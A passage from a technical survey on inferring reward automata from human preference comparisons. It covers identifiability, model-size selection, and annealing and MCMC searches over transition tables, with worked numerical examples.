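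In the example, let φ(q0) = 0 and φ(q1) = 5. Every transition except the first pickup of the key is a loop, so the only effect is to add 5 to the reward for that pickup. "k t" and "t k" both end in q1, so both returns rise by 5 and the predicted 73% does not change.

How much remains free depends on which trajectories people compare. Given the correct table for the example, unlimited answers determine this many independent combinations of its six rewards:

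| Trajectories compared | Combinations determined | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths, all endings | 6 | nothing |
| Equal length, all endings | 5 | a constant added to every reward |
| Equal length, always ending with the key | 4 | the constant and the reward for the first key |
| Only "k t" against "t k" | 1 | everything except the gap between the two treasure rewards |

Comparing trajectories of different lengths can isolate the reward for a single step. For example, comparing "k t" with "k" directly measures the reward for the treasure with the key. If people compare every label sequence with the same sequence without its last step, their answers determine the output at every step. The only remaining ambiguity comes from renamed, split and unreached states.

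### Identifying rewards from preferences

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) derives the corresponding ambiguities for ordinary reward functions, assuming unlimited Bradley-Terry answers. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function except for potential-shaping terms (with equal potentials for all starting states) and rewards on transitions that the agent can't reach. Comparisons of fragments, including single steps and empty fragments, determine the reward of every possible transition.

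Skalse and colleagues assume that complete trajectories never end and that the discount factor is below 1, so the discounted potential of later states approaches zero. Potential terms therefore cancel in every comparison, and they also leave the optimal policy unchanged. Neither is guaranteed for the finite, undiscounted trajectories used here. In the example, an agent rewarded 5 for the key might fetch it and ignore a distant treasure. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when trajectories have a minimum or maximum length, as recorded runs usually do.

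They also show that noisy answers can contain more information than error-free ones. With Bradley-Terry noise, the frequency of each answer reveals the size of the difference in return, while error-free answers reveal only its sign. For example, suppose one automaton gives "k t", "k t t" and "k t t t" returns of 1, 2 and 3, and another, with more states, gives them 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Both put the three sequences in the same order, so error-free comparisons of them can't reveal the extra states.

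This advantage depends on the logistic curve being right. A choice curve that flattens out quickly, for example, would explain the earlier answers about second and third treasures without any extra automaton states. An analyst who assumes the wrong curve can end up with states that correct for the curve's error instead of representing memory.

Many applications don't need to recover the true reward function. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers would let us infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. An incorrect reward table can meet that standard. The standard is weak for reward automata, whose main attraction is that people can read them.

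Identification also requires well-chosen questions. Drago and colleagues study memoryless rewards that vary by time step and find that one constant per time step stays free under the Bradley-Terry model. If people could report exact choice probabilities, H(SA − 1) comparisons would determine the rest, or 90 in the earlier case of ten steps and ten state-action pairs. Within each time step, these comparisons connect all the state-action pairs without forming a loop. Real people give single answers, so the most efficient questions for estimating the rewards are those that split people close to 50-50. But telling two automata apart requires a question on which they predict different splits.

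In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) also let people answer "equivalent" or "incomparable". They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that a person judges several objectives at once. With one objective, varied enough comparisons identify the reward completely once the features are fixed. With two, they do not determine which objective is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers. Extra hidden structure makes identification harder here too, and the loss is no longer convex.

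### Visiting every state is not enough

Murjani and Patel (2026) show in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that checking whether the recorded trajectories visit every automaton state can fail completely as a safeguard. They study automata whose state depends on past actions and observations and determines the probabilities of the next observation. Their learner sees an observation, which can include a reward, at every step.

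Murjani and Patel ask whether data collected under a fixed policy can separate two fully specified candidates. If both candidates give the same probability to every history that the policy can produce, any data multiply the analyst's belief in each by the same factor, so the ratio of the two beliefs, called the posterior odds, never changes. They call these odds frozen, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

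Their main example is a T-maze, a corridor with a fork at the end. The agent first sees a cue, left or right, and at each step it can wait or run. One candidate automaton has three states and stores the cue, which running then reveals. The other has a single state, and every observation is a coin toss. Waiting produces a coin toss in both.

Suppose the recorded agent always waits. It reaches each of the two cue-remembering states half the time, so the data cover every state but contain no evidence for or against memory. One run in which the agent saw "left", ran and saw "right" would decide between the two automata, since its probability is 0 under the automaton with memory and 1/4 under the one without.

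To detect this in general, Murjani and Patel run both automata side by side on the same history. Their joint condition is a pair of states, one from each. A search starts from the initial pair, follows every transition that the policy can produce, and checks at each pair whether the output probabilities differ for any action the policy takes. If no reachable pair differs, the candidates are equivalent under that policy. Otherwise the search returns a differing pair and an action, which together describe the missing experiment. (This version assumes that the actions available to the policy don't depend on history.)

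The test agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models tried, and it took 4.65 seconds to certify a case with about a million state pairs. It can only compare two specified candidates. Whether a data set identifies one automaton among all those of a given size remains an open problem.

### From observed outputs to sums

The frozen-odds argument applies directly to comparisons. If the offset between two automata is constant within every connected group, each answer has the same probability under both, so the answers never change the odds between them. Comparisons can also leave the odds unchanged when observed outputs would change them.

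The trajectories "t n k k t n" and "n t k t n k" each use all six transitions of the key-and-treasure automaton exactly once. Both count vectors are therefore (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), their difference is zero, and the automaton predicts 50% whatever the rewards. A one-state automaton also predicts 50%, because both trajectories contain two of each label, so even a million answers to this comparison would be no evidence for memory. Someone who saw the reward at each step could learn all six transition rewards from either trajectory alone.

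The side-by-side test also has to change, because two automata can give different rewards at individual steps and still agree on the totals. Murjani and Patel face a similar problem with products of probabilities, where histories can have equal overall probabilities by coincidence because ½ × ⅔ equals ⅓ × 1. They avoid it by comparing outputs one step at a time. Comparisons don't show those outputs, but the test can instead keep a running offset, which is one automaton's total reward so far minus the other's.

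Suppose people may compare any two trajectories that finish in the same pair of states. The search records the running offset when it first reaches a pair. If it later reaches that pair by another route with a different offset, the automata are distinguishable. Adding the same ending to both routes changes both offsets equally, so the two complete trajectories still have different offsets, and comparing them distinguishes the automata.

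For example, the treasure automaton from earlier gives a reward of 1 for every k before the agent reaches the treasure. Its running offset from the key automaton (treasure automaton minus key automaton) rises to 1 and returns to 0 on "k t", and stays at 0 on "t k". Both trajectories end at the same pair of states with the same offset, so comparing them cannot separate the two automata. But "k k t" ends at that pair with an offset of 1, so comparing it with "k t" does separate them. With β = 1, the predicted probability that "k k t" is preferred is 50% under the key automaton and 73% under the treasure automaton.

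If people can compare trajectories with different endings, all the final offsets in a connected group must match too. If they can only compare trajectories of one fixed length, the search must track the step count as well as the pair of states, which multiplies the work by that length.

Automata theorists use a closely related method called "weight pushing", which Mohri describes in a survey of algorithms for weighted automata. It moves numbers along an automaton's paths towards its start without changing any path's total. Two deterministic automata compute the same totals if they match after pushing, with each label and its number treated as a single symbol. Merging equivalent states after pushing gives a smallest automaton and removes split states that differ only in where their rewards are placed.

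Mohri's method for choosing how much to push can fail when some weights are negative. *Simpler and More General Minimization for Weighted Finite-State Automata* (Eisner, 2003) gives a version that works for any weights that can be divided. When weights are summed, dividing means subtracting, so this version covers negative rewards. The smallest automaton is unique except for its state names and the placement of its weights. A weighted automaton may also have a weight for stopping in each state, which offsets the change that pushing makes to a path's total. A reward automaton has no stopping weights, so pushing its rewards is safe only when the compared trajectories end in the same state.

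Fitted rewards are hard to test for equality because two estimates of the same number almost never match exactly. Murjani and Patel use a tolerance instead, which gives the right result if every estimation error is below a quarter of the smallest real gap in output probabilities and the tolerance lies in a suitable range. Sums would need a wider tolerance, because errors in step rewards can add up over a long trajectory.

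Even when comparisons can tell two automata apart, they may do so slowly. In Murjani and Patel's tests on corridors, the action that reveals the difference comes at the far end, which random exploration rarely reaches. With eight steps and five recorded runs, a designed experiment produced evidence equivalent to odds of about 1,000 to 1, while random exploration produced roughly 1.1 to 1. Designed experiments had no advantage in their four small test environments. Randomly chosen comparisons probably have the same weakness as random exploration when an automaton has to remember something for a long time.

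Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for some two-step problems with a reward described by d numbers, the number of runs needed to learn a good policy grows about as d² when learning from step rewards, but exponentially in d when learning from totals. These problems use non-linear rewards, so the result doesn't apply to fitting the rewards of a known table. The paper also gives conditions under which totals, and even Bradley-Terry comparisons, are nearly as efficient as step rewards.

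### Why the likelihood always accepts another state

*Reward Machines* (2020) notes that a one-state machine can express any Markovian reward. One state is therefore the natural baseline, and each additional state needs evidence that the reward depends on history. The maximum likelihood can't provide that evidence, because splitting a state in two leaves every return unchanged, so the best automaton with more states always fits at least as well.

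Adding a state usually improves the fit, even if the extra state captures only chance patterns. At the extreme, an automaton can have a separate state for every beginning of every trajectory in the data. No two trajectories then end with the same transition, so the reward on a trajectory's last transition can set its return to any value. If people answered each question once and their answers contain no cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), such an automaton can fit every answer as closely as one likes, yet it provides no information about trajectories outside the data.

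### What the second state costs

One way to set the size is to subtract a charge for complexity from the log-likelihood. In the running example, where 73 of 100 people choose "k t" over "t k", the second state gains 11.0 nats. (A nat is one unit of natural log-likelihood, so this gain makes the answers about 59,000 times as probable.)

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies a penalty of ½ ln N for each fitted number, where N is the number of observations, so the penalty is 2.3 nats each with 100 answers. A second state adds three rewards, for a penalty of 6.9 nats. BIC has no penalty for the transition table, but specifying one of 64 tables adds ln 64, or 4.2 nats. The total of 11.1 nats narrowly exceeds the gain in log-likelihood, so the analyst keeps one state.

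That calculation is wrong because this question measures only one combination of rewards, the difference between the two treasure rewards. BIC approximates the likelihood averaged over all plausible reward values. In a direction that the comparisons measure, the likelihood has a peak whose width shrinks as 1/√N, so averaging lowers the log-likelihood by about ½ ln N from its maximum, while in a direction they don't measure, the likelihood is flat and averaging doesn't lower it. The correct penalty is 2.3 for the one measurable combination plus 4.2 for the table, or 6.5, and the second state is clearly justified.

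If 73% of people kept choosing "k t", an analyst using the correct count would accept the second state after 57 answers, but one using the naive count would need 101. For larger automata, the naive count's error grows with every reward that the comparisons fail to measure. The correct count is the rank of the vectors xᵢ, the number of them that are linearly independent. The rank depends on the transition table, so an analyst comparing many tables has to recompute it for each.

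Another weakness of BIC is that the approximation behind its ½ ln N penalty fails when the answers are unanimous, because the best-fitting rewards are then infinite.

### Description length, priors and held-out comparisons

Minimum description length selects the automaton that gives the shortest total message, which consists of the automaton followed by the answers, encoded using its predictions. For n states and m labels, encoding the transition table takes nm ln n nats. This is the ln 64 above for two states and three labels, and 27.7 nats for four states and five labels.

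This approach makes overcounting easier to notice, since there is no reason to transmit a reward or table entry that affects no answer. Only two table entries, the states that k and t lead to from q0, affect the comparison of "k t" with "t k".

| What the analyst pays for | Cost in nats | States chosen (gain 11.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Three extra rewards and the whole table | 11.1 | one |
| One measurable combination and the whole table | 6.5 | two |
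| One measurable combination and two table entries | 3.7 | two |

The answers are strong evidence for a second state but almost no evidence about what that state records. The two trajectories have different count vectors unless both k and t leave the automaton in q0, so 48 of the 64 tables can fit the 73% perfectly, including those of the key automaton and the treasure automaton.

A Bayesian analysis can treat these as separate questions. It can give each reward a normal prior with variance one half, which matches the ridge penalty with λ = 1, and give all 64 tables equal probability. Averaging over both rewards and tables then gives two states a gain of about 8.7 nats over one, or odds of nearly 6,000 to 1 if the two options were equally probable beforehand. The probability of any particular table stays low because it is divided among the 48 tables that fit.

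When the answers can't separate two tables, the choice between them depends on the prior, and more answers to the same question won't change that. A prior can favour tables with few changes of state, as Topper and colleagues' does, or use what people know about the task. Murjani and Patel tried using such knowledge on the T-maze, with observed outputs, by translating sentences into restrictions on the 229 possible structures with up to three states. The sentence "History matters" left 179 structures, and a more specific sentence left 19. The more specific sentences helped most when data were scarce. A false sentence that gave the true structure zero probability could never be corrected, but mixing in even a little of the uniform prior was enough for recovery.

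Averaging over unknown output probabilities also stopped their method from adding states too early. With only two recorded runs of the T-maze, the method favoured the one-state automaton in 7 of 12 repetitions, although the true one has three states. With ten runs, it did so in only 1 of 48 repetitions across four environments. Comparisons contain much less information per trajectory, so the method should need more trajectories before it favours the larger automaton.

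The analyst can choose the number of states without counting parameters by fitting automata of each size to some of the answers and keeping the size that best predicts the rest. Drago, Mussi and colleagues suggest this method for choosing an unknown number of objectives, although their own analysis assumes that the number is known. However, held-out scores are noisy. Even if the two-state automaton predicts the true 73% exactly, it will do worse than the one-state automaton on 20 held-out answers about 15% of the time.

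Holding out whole questions is a harder and more useful test than holding out answers at random. A random split of the 100 answers to "k t" against "t k" puts the same question in both parts, and all 48 tables predict the held-out answers equally well. When fitted to that one question with the rewards given above, the key automaton predicts that "k" will be preferred to "n" 50% of the time, and the treasure automaton predicts 73%, so a few dozen answers to this new question would usually show which automaton is wrong.

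## How does a search over automata alternate with the fitting of rewards?

For a given transition table, a convex fit gives the best rewards. The search can therefore be over tables alone, with the rewards refitted after each change to the table. This search is difficult because there are many tables, and it can reach a poor one that no small change improves.

### The size of the search

Three states and four labels allow 3^12 = 531,441 transition tables, because each of the 12 entries can be any of the three states. In 45,441 of them, the automaton can never reach at least one of its states. The other 486,000 form pairs that differ only in the names of the two non-starting states, which leaves 243,000 distinct automata. If one fit takes a hundredth of a second, a computer can try them all in about 40 minutes and is certain to find the best one, so a problem this small doesn't need a more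 sophisticated search. Four states and five labels allow about a trillion tables, which would take about 350 years at the same speed, or decades if duplicates are skipped.

Rahmani and Fu's NP-completeness result means that no fast method works for every data set unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Checking a proposed automaton is quick, since this only requires running it over both sequences in each comparison. To show that finding one with at most k states is hard, they start from an older NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether an automaton with k states can accept every sequence in one given set and reject every sequence in another. They turn this into comparisons by ranking the accepted sequences equal to one another, the rejected sequences equal to one another, and every accepted sequence above every rejected one. An automaton with k states fits these comparisons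 exactly when one with k states solves the older problem, so a fast method for comparisons would also give a fast method for that problem.

Their automaton ranks the states in which sequences end and sums no rewards, so the proof doesn't directly cover returns. A sum can separate the sequences to accept from those to reject without any memory, for instance by counting labels. A small change to the construction extends the proof to returns. It adds a new label, #, and assumes that a person prefers "s #" to "s" for every sequence s that the automaton must accept, and "s" to "s #" for every sequence it must reject. The two trajectories in a pair differ only in the last step, so each answer gives the sign of the reward for # in the state where s ends. The states with a positive reward for # are then the accepting ones, and the rest of the proof still holds. Maximising the likelihood for a fixed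 number of states is at least as hard, because the likelihood can approach 1 only if some automaton orders every pair correctly.

### Merging states

Although the problem is hard in the worst case, a method can still work on favourable data. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm starts with a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every beginning of every sequence in the data. It uses the comparisons to rank the states where compared sequences end, and leaves the other states unranked. It then tries to merge each state, in a fixed order, with an earlier one. When two states merge, the states they lead to on the same label must also merge, and so on down the tree. If this would join two states with different ranks, the algorithm cancels the merge and tries the next candidate.

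The algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time if the data are rich enough. Together, the sequences must use every transition, and at least one must end in each state. For any two states that differ, the comparisons must include or imply one that distinguishes them. The comparisons must also determine how all the sequences in the data rank against each other.

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on a task in which a robot pollinates three kinds of flower, using noise-free comparisons that a program computed from a known automaton. When they compared every sequence with a third of the others, the algorithm found the correct automaton in 1 of 10 samples of 50 sequences and in 9 of 10 samples of 700. It did worse with 300 sequences (3 of 10) than with 200 (6 of 10), because the comparisons in the larger samples often did not determine the ranking. When they compared every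 sequence with half of the others, it found the correct automaton in 9 of 10 samples of 200 sequences, which still required thousands of comparisons for a small automaton.

The test for a bad merge doesn't work when rewards are summed and answers are noisy. A return belongs to a whole path, so a state has no rank of its own that could conflict with another's, and a single mistaken answer could permanently block a correct merge. A search can still use merging as one way to change the automaton if it scores each result by its likelihood.

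### The alternating search

The score of a table is the penalised log-likelihood with the best rewards for that table:

J(δ) = max over w of [L(δ, w) − λ Σⱼ wⱼ²] − C(δ),

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty and C(δ) is the charge for size. The search then runs as follows.

```
choose a starting table δ
run δ over every trajectory to get the count differences x
fit the rewards w and compute the score J
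repeat until the step limit:
    make a new table δ′ by one random change:
        redirect   send one transition to a different state
        split      copy a state and send some of its incoming
                   transitions to the copy
        merge      replace two states by one
    rerun δ′ over the affected trajectories to get x′
    fit the rewards w′, starting from w, and compute J′
    if J′ ≥ J, accept
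    otherwise accept with probability exp((J′ − J) / T)
    if accepted, replace δ, x, w and J by the new versions
    keep a copy of the best automaton so far
    lower the annealing temperature T
return the best automaton
```

After a redirect, only the trajectories whose old count vectors have a nonzero count for the redirected transition need a rerun. Starting the fit from the old rewards saves time but doesn't change the answer, because with a ridge penalty the loss has only one minimum. After a split, the copy starts with the same rewards as the original, so every return is unchanged until the fit gives the two states different rewards. For each label, a merge keeps one of the two old states' outgoing transitions, and the average of the two transitions' rewards is a sensible starting point.

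With T close to zero, the search never accepts a worse table, so it is hill climbing. A higher T lets it accept some worse tables, and lowering T gradually is called simulated annealing.

### One accepted and one rejected change

Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer "k t" to "t k", and 88 of another 100 prefer "k t t" to "t t k". The key-and-treasure automaton predicts these proportions when β = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let λ = 0 and let the size penalty be ½ ln N for each combination of rewards that the comparisons measure, plus nm ln n for the transition table.

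The search starts with a one-state automaton, which ignores order and so predicts 50% for both questions. The log-likelihood is 200 × log 0.5, or −138.6.

The search first proposes a split that sends k from q0 to a new state q1, with every transition from q1 leading back to q1. The count differences become (0, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0) for the first question and (0, −2, 0, 0, 2, 0) for the second. The fit sets the gap between the two treasure rewards to about 0.995, which predicts 73% for the first question and 88% for the second, and the log-likelihood rises by 43.6 to −95.0. The second state adds a penalty of 2.6 nats for the newly measured combination and 4.2 for the table, so the score rises by 36.8 and the search accepts the split.

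The second proposal redirects t from q0 to q1, so that either event changes the state. Both questions then have the count difference (1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0), so any choice of rewards predicts the same probability for both, and the best fit is 80.5%. The log-likelihood falls to −98.7 while the penalty stays the same. Hill climbing rejects this change, and annealing with T = 1 accepts it only 2.6% of the time.

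### Where a search gets stuck

The example is small enough to score all 64 two-state tables on these data.

| Best log-likelihood | Tables | Predictions for the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| −95.0 | 8 | 73% and 88% |
| −98.7 | 24 | 80.5% and 80.5% |
| −127.6 | 16 | 73% and 50% |
| −138.6 | 16 | 50% and 50% |

The eight best tables differ only in where n leads and where k leads from q1, and no compared trajectory tests these transitions.

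A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at eight of the 24 tables with a log-likelihood of −98.7, including the treasure automaton. In that automaton, t leads from q0 to q1 and k does not, but the best tables have the reverse, so both entries have to change. Changing t first lowers the log-likelihood to −138.6, while changing k first leaves it at −98.7. A search that also accepts ties can therefore change k first and then t.

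Starting again from a random table is the simplest remedy. If the search always takes the redirect with the largest gain, a quarter of the 64 starting tables lead to a dead end, so three random starts all fail only once in 64 times. Larger problems can be far less forgiving. If one run in a hundred succeeds, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. (Reward trees, which *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) fits to comparisons, can lock in early choices in a similar way.)

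Genetic local search keeps several candidates, combines them and improves each one with small changes. In *Noise-robust reward machine induction via probabilistic modeling and genetic local search*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present PI-GLS, a system that uses this search to refine reward machines and Bayesian inference to handle unreliable labels. They report that agents trained with the resulting machines matched agents with hand-written ones even under severe noise. However, the noise is in what the agent perceives, and the system learns during reinforcement learning, not from comparisons. A search over comparisons would also have to match up the states of two automata before combining them, because state names are arbitrary and "q2" may mean different things in each.

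### The annealing search of Topper and colleagues

Topper and colleagues ran into the same kind of local optimum while inferring reward machines from demonstrations. With n states, m labels and g allowed rewards, there are n^(nm) × g^(nm) candidate combinations of transition and reward tables, or about 2.2 billion for three states, four labels and two rewards.

They assume that the expert usually picks actions with a high long-term reward. For a candidate machine R and a demonstration D, the likelihood is

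P(D | R) ∝ Πᵢ exp(α Q(sᵢ, hᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(α Q(sᵢ, hᵢ, a)).

Here sᵢ is the environment state at the i-th step, hᵢ is the sequence of labels seen up to then, and aᵢ is the action the expert took. Q is the highest expected total reward that can still be collected after an action, given the machine state that the labels lead to. α plays the same role as choice sharpness. Q depends on the best future behaviour, so the search has to solve a planning problem for every machine it considers.

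At first Topper and colleagues changed one entry of either table at a time, but they found that escaping a local optimum often took several changes at once. They then changed each entry independently with probability p, with at least one change per step, and lowered p from 0.5 to 1/16 or 1/12 during the run. For three states and four labels, the two tables have 24 entries, so a step would change 12 of them on average at the start and 1.5 at the end with p = 1/16. The search only considers machines that can reach all their states and that give a nonzero reward somewhere.

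The choice of α caused another problem. If it is too low, machines that fit the demonstrations worse can look more plausible than the true one. If it is too high, even similar machines have wildly different likelihoods and the search gets stuck. They set α to 50 and relied on the annealing temperature to smooth out the differences. The standard rule raises the whole ratio of posterior probabilities to the power 1/T, but this flattens the prior as well. They applied the temperature to the likelihood only and accepted a new machine R₂ in place of R₁ with probability

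min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂) / P(R₁)).

Suppose the current machine and a new one fit equally well, but the prior makes the new one a third as probable. With T = 200, the standard rule accepts the new machine 99.5% of the time, while the modified rule accepts it 33% of the time. Their prior favours transitions that stay in the same state (probability 3/5 each) and transitions that give no reward (3/4 each). With three states, a transition is therefore three times as likely to stay in the same state as to move to any particular other state. They had first tried a prior that treated all machines alike.

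They tested the method on three grid worlds. In the first, an agent has to reach a charging station without touching lava, and has to dry off with a towel if it gets wet on the way. In the second, the agent delivers coffee to an office while avoiding decorations. The third adds a machine with stronger coffee, which is worth 2 instead of 1. They ran each search three times, kept the automaton with the highest score, trained an agent on it and measured the true reward the agent collected.

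| | Recharge | Coffee | Two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton states (given) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations × steps | 1,000 × 25 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 100 |
| Machines tried per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Trained agent's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The agents could beat the expert because the expert sometimes made mistakes on purpose, while the agents followed the inferred rewards exactly. The results are good given how few machines the search tried. But the search was given the number of states and the possible rewards, and, as in Zhou and Li's experiments, a high reward doesn't show that it found the right machine. Topper and colleagues did not compare their search with the only earlier method for roughly the same problem, because that method would have taken weeks or months to run.

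### What changes with comparisons

Most of this design also works with comparisons instead of demonstrations, because the multiple changes per step, the prior and the modified acceptance rule don't depend on the kind of data. The likelihood has to change, and basing it on comparisons makes the search easier in two ways.

Scoring a candidate automaton doesn't require planning. With 1,000 comparisons between pairs of 50-step trajectories, it takes 100,000 table lookups, regardless of the environment's size. Planning may take no more computation than that in a tiny grid world, but it takes more as the environment grows. It also requires a model of what each action does, whereas scoring with comparisons uses neither that model nor the actions.

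The search also no longer has to include the rewards. In the demonstration likelihood, Q is the value of the best plan, which changes with the rewards, so the log-likelihood can have many local maxima even when the automaton's structure is fixed. With comparisons, a convex fit finds the best real-valued rewards without a preset list of possible values. For three states and four labels, this cuts the random search from 2.2 billion candidates to 531,441.

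The temperatures need resetting. Topper and colleagues started between 100,000 and 1,000,000 because their likelihood ratios were extreme. In the worked example, the log-likelihoods of all 64 tables lie within 44 nats of each other, so a starting temperature of about ten would let the search move freely among them.

Comparisons, however, carry less information than demonstrations. A thousand demonstrations of 25 steps contain 25,000 choices of action, each of which gives evidence about the machine's state at that moment, while a thousand comparisons give at most a thousand bits. More candidate tables will therefore fit equally well, and a search on comparisons may move among these tables more often than it gets stuck at a bad one.

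### Finding the structure first

Some methods settle the transition table first and then fit the rewards once, without alternating. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) does this using an agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action after each history. If these probabilities differ in the same environment state after two label histories, those histories must have led to different automaton states. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a SAT solver (a program that looks for true-or-false assignments satisfying a set of logical conditions) searches for a table that meets all the constraints. The search starts with one automaton state and adds one at a time until it finds such a table. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method then finds the rewards.

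They prove that histories up to length |S|u² are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of automaton states. For a patrol task in a 16-cell grid with four automaton states, the bound is 256, but histories of length 6 were enough to rule out every table except the true one and its renamings. The solver took 7 seconds with 168,341 constraints. When they added the assumption that repeating a label never changes the state again, 7,264 constraints were enough and the time fell to 0.8 seconds.

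This kind of data can fail to distinguish success from failure, as it does in a block-stacking task. After finishing the task, the agent receives a reward of 1 forever. If it makes a forbidden stack on the way, it receives 0.2 once and then 0 forever. In both cases, the agent's later actions don't affect its reward, so its policy is equally random after success and failure. More than 1,000 four-state tables fit the data, and so did one with three states. One comparison between a successful and a failed run would be enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

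Shehab and colleagues (2026) also infer the labels, and the number of constraints then becomes a serious problem. On the patrol task, histories of length 9 produced 414 million constraints, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The researchers therefore asked only about selected pairs of histories. They sampled tables that still fitted the data and looked for pairs that about half of these tables sent to the same state and half to different states, so that an answer could eliminate many tables. This method needed 292,000 constraints and half the running time. In 29 of 30 trials with the larger sample, it left only the correct solution and its renamings, whereas randomly chosen pairs left 378 candidates on average. The same idea would suit comparisons, where each answer takes a person's time.

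Hsiung and colleagues also use comparisons to find the automaton's structure before its values, but with a different method. Their algorithm, REMAP, keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of sequences and whose columns are endings. Each cell holds an unknown value, and when the teacher calls two sequences equally good, the algorithm treats their values as one unknown. Beginnings with identical rows become one state. This produces an automaton whose outputs are unknowns, and a solver then picks numbers for them from a known finite set. The comparisons determine only the order of these numbers, so the teacher also supplies the correct output whenever it rejects a proposed automaton, which determines the exact values.

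This method relies on the value of a sequence depending only on its final state. For summed rewards, a different test can show that two beginnings, u and v, lead to different states. People compare "u y" with "u z", and "v y" with "v z", where y and z are two endings. In each comparison, the rewards from the shared beginning cancel. If u and v lead to the same state, the difference in return is the same in both comparisons, so people should split in the same proportion. In the key-and-treasure example, 73% should prefer "k t" to "k n", but only 50% should prefer "n t" to "n n", so "k" and "n" must lead to different states, whatever the rewards are.

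With 100 answers to each question, the gap of 23 percentage points is more than three times its standard error. Such tests could provide constraints for a SAT solver, but they need matched questions, which existing data sets rarely contain. At the usual 5% level, one in 20 tests of equivalent beginnings would also wrongly require separate states, and the solver would have to satisfy those constraints. The alternating search would only weigh each result against the other evidence.

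### Optimising, sampling or averaging the rewards

An alternating search finds the best-fitting rewards for each table. A Bayesian search can instead sample tables and rewards together, or average over all plausible rewards for each table.

Sampling the table and the rewards together is easy to program but can reject good tables. Suppose the search is at the treasure automaton and has fitted its rewards, so that picking up the key is worth about 1.42 more before the treasure is picked up than after. The search then proposes the key automaton with the old rewards. The key automaton's predictions depend on its two treasure rewards, which are still equal, so it predicts 50% for both questions. The log-likelihood falls by 40, and the search almost certainly rejects the proposal. With refitted rewards, the same change would have raised the log-likelihood by 3.7. A joint sampler can still reach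 the key automaton, but only if the rewards first drift to values that suit both tables.

Averaging the likelihood over rewards avoids this, because each table's score no longer depends on particular reward values. It also replaces the ½ ln N penalty, so the search itself needs a prior only over the tables. With the same normal prior as before, the average likelihood of the key automaton is about 41.0 nats above that of the one-state automaton, compared with 43.6 nats with the best-fitting rewards.

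However, the average has no simple formula. Murjani and Patel can average exactly because their unknowns are outcome probabilities, which have a convenient prior (the Dirichlet). Logistic choices have no such prior, so the usual substitute is Laplace's approximation, which fits the rewards and then uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the width of the posterior's peak. It needs the same convex fit as the alternating search plus one determinant, which takes little extra computation. It would be a good default for automata with few rewards.

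### Markov chain Monte Carlo over automata

Averaging over the rewards still leaves the question of which tables to report. Markov chain Monte Carlo answers it by wandering through the tables so that, in the long run, it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo using Tree-Based Priors on Model Structure* (2013) sets out the standard method, Metropolis-Hastings, for searches over model structures. From a model M, the chain proposes M′ with probability q(M′ | M) and accepts with probability

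min(1, [P(M′ | D) q(M | M′)] / [P(M | D) q(M′ | M)]).

The two q terms correct for changes that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. A one-state automaton with three labels can split into two states in 56 ways that leave the second state reachable, but a merge of the two has only one result. If the chain picks each split with equal probability, the correction multiplies the acceptance ratio for a split by 56. (If the chain also samples rewards, it has to correct for the new rewards that a split brings in. This is called reversible-jump sampling, and Topper and colleagues suggest it for learning the number of states.)

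Statisticians face the same problem when they fit mixtures with an unknown number of components. *Bayesian Nonparametric Modeling of Higher Order Markov Chains* (2015) calls reversible jump the most common solution for mixtures, but instead averages out some of the parameters and then samples the number of components from an exact formula. With Bradley-Terry answers, Laplace's approximation would have to replace that formula.

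In the worked example, if all 64 tables are equally probable beforehand, the eight best share about 93% of the posterior probability, or less than 12% each. A sampler would visit them equally often, and a reader would see that the comparisons determine where k and t lead from q0 but not where n leads. An optimiser returns whichever of the eight it found first, and its output doesn't reveal the other seven. Running the sampler for longer won't distinguish between the eight, as Murjani and Patel's frozen-odds result implies.

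### What a convergence guarantee is worth

Metropolis-Hastings converges to the right probabilities under weak conditions, mainly that the chain can get from any model to any other, but these conditions don't guarantee that it converges quickly. Eaton and Murphy (2012), in *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC*, studied searches over networks of cause and effect, where chains that make small local changes can move between good structures very slowly. They used an exact calculation to propose better changes, and their chain converged faster and predicted new data better. A search over automata could similarly favour changes to transitions that appear in badly predicted comparisons, as long as its acceptance rule includes the q terms.

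Restarts need more care in sampling than in optimising. *Learning Fast-Mixing Models for Structured Prediction* (2015) describes a chain with three states, two of which trap it for about 1/δ steps, where δ is a small escape probability. A shorter run stays almost entirely in one trap, so it represents the whole distribution poorly. Random restarts let the chain reach both traps, but the time it spends in each depends partly on where the restarts land. This bias disappears only if restarts are much rarer than escapes, and then they hardly speed up the chain. The bias is harmless in optimising, because only the best table matters.

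Simulated annealing also has a guarantee, but only if the temperature falls no faster than c / ln(t) at step t, where c is the depth of the deepest trap. If that trap is 40 nats deep, like the one that blocks the joint sampler above, the temperature cannot reach 1 before step e^40, which is more than 10^17. Topper and colleagues cooled from 500,000 to 200 in about 1,900 steps on the recharging task. That is a reasonable choice, but it is too fast for the guarantee to apply, so their results are supported only by their experiments.

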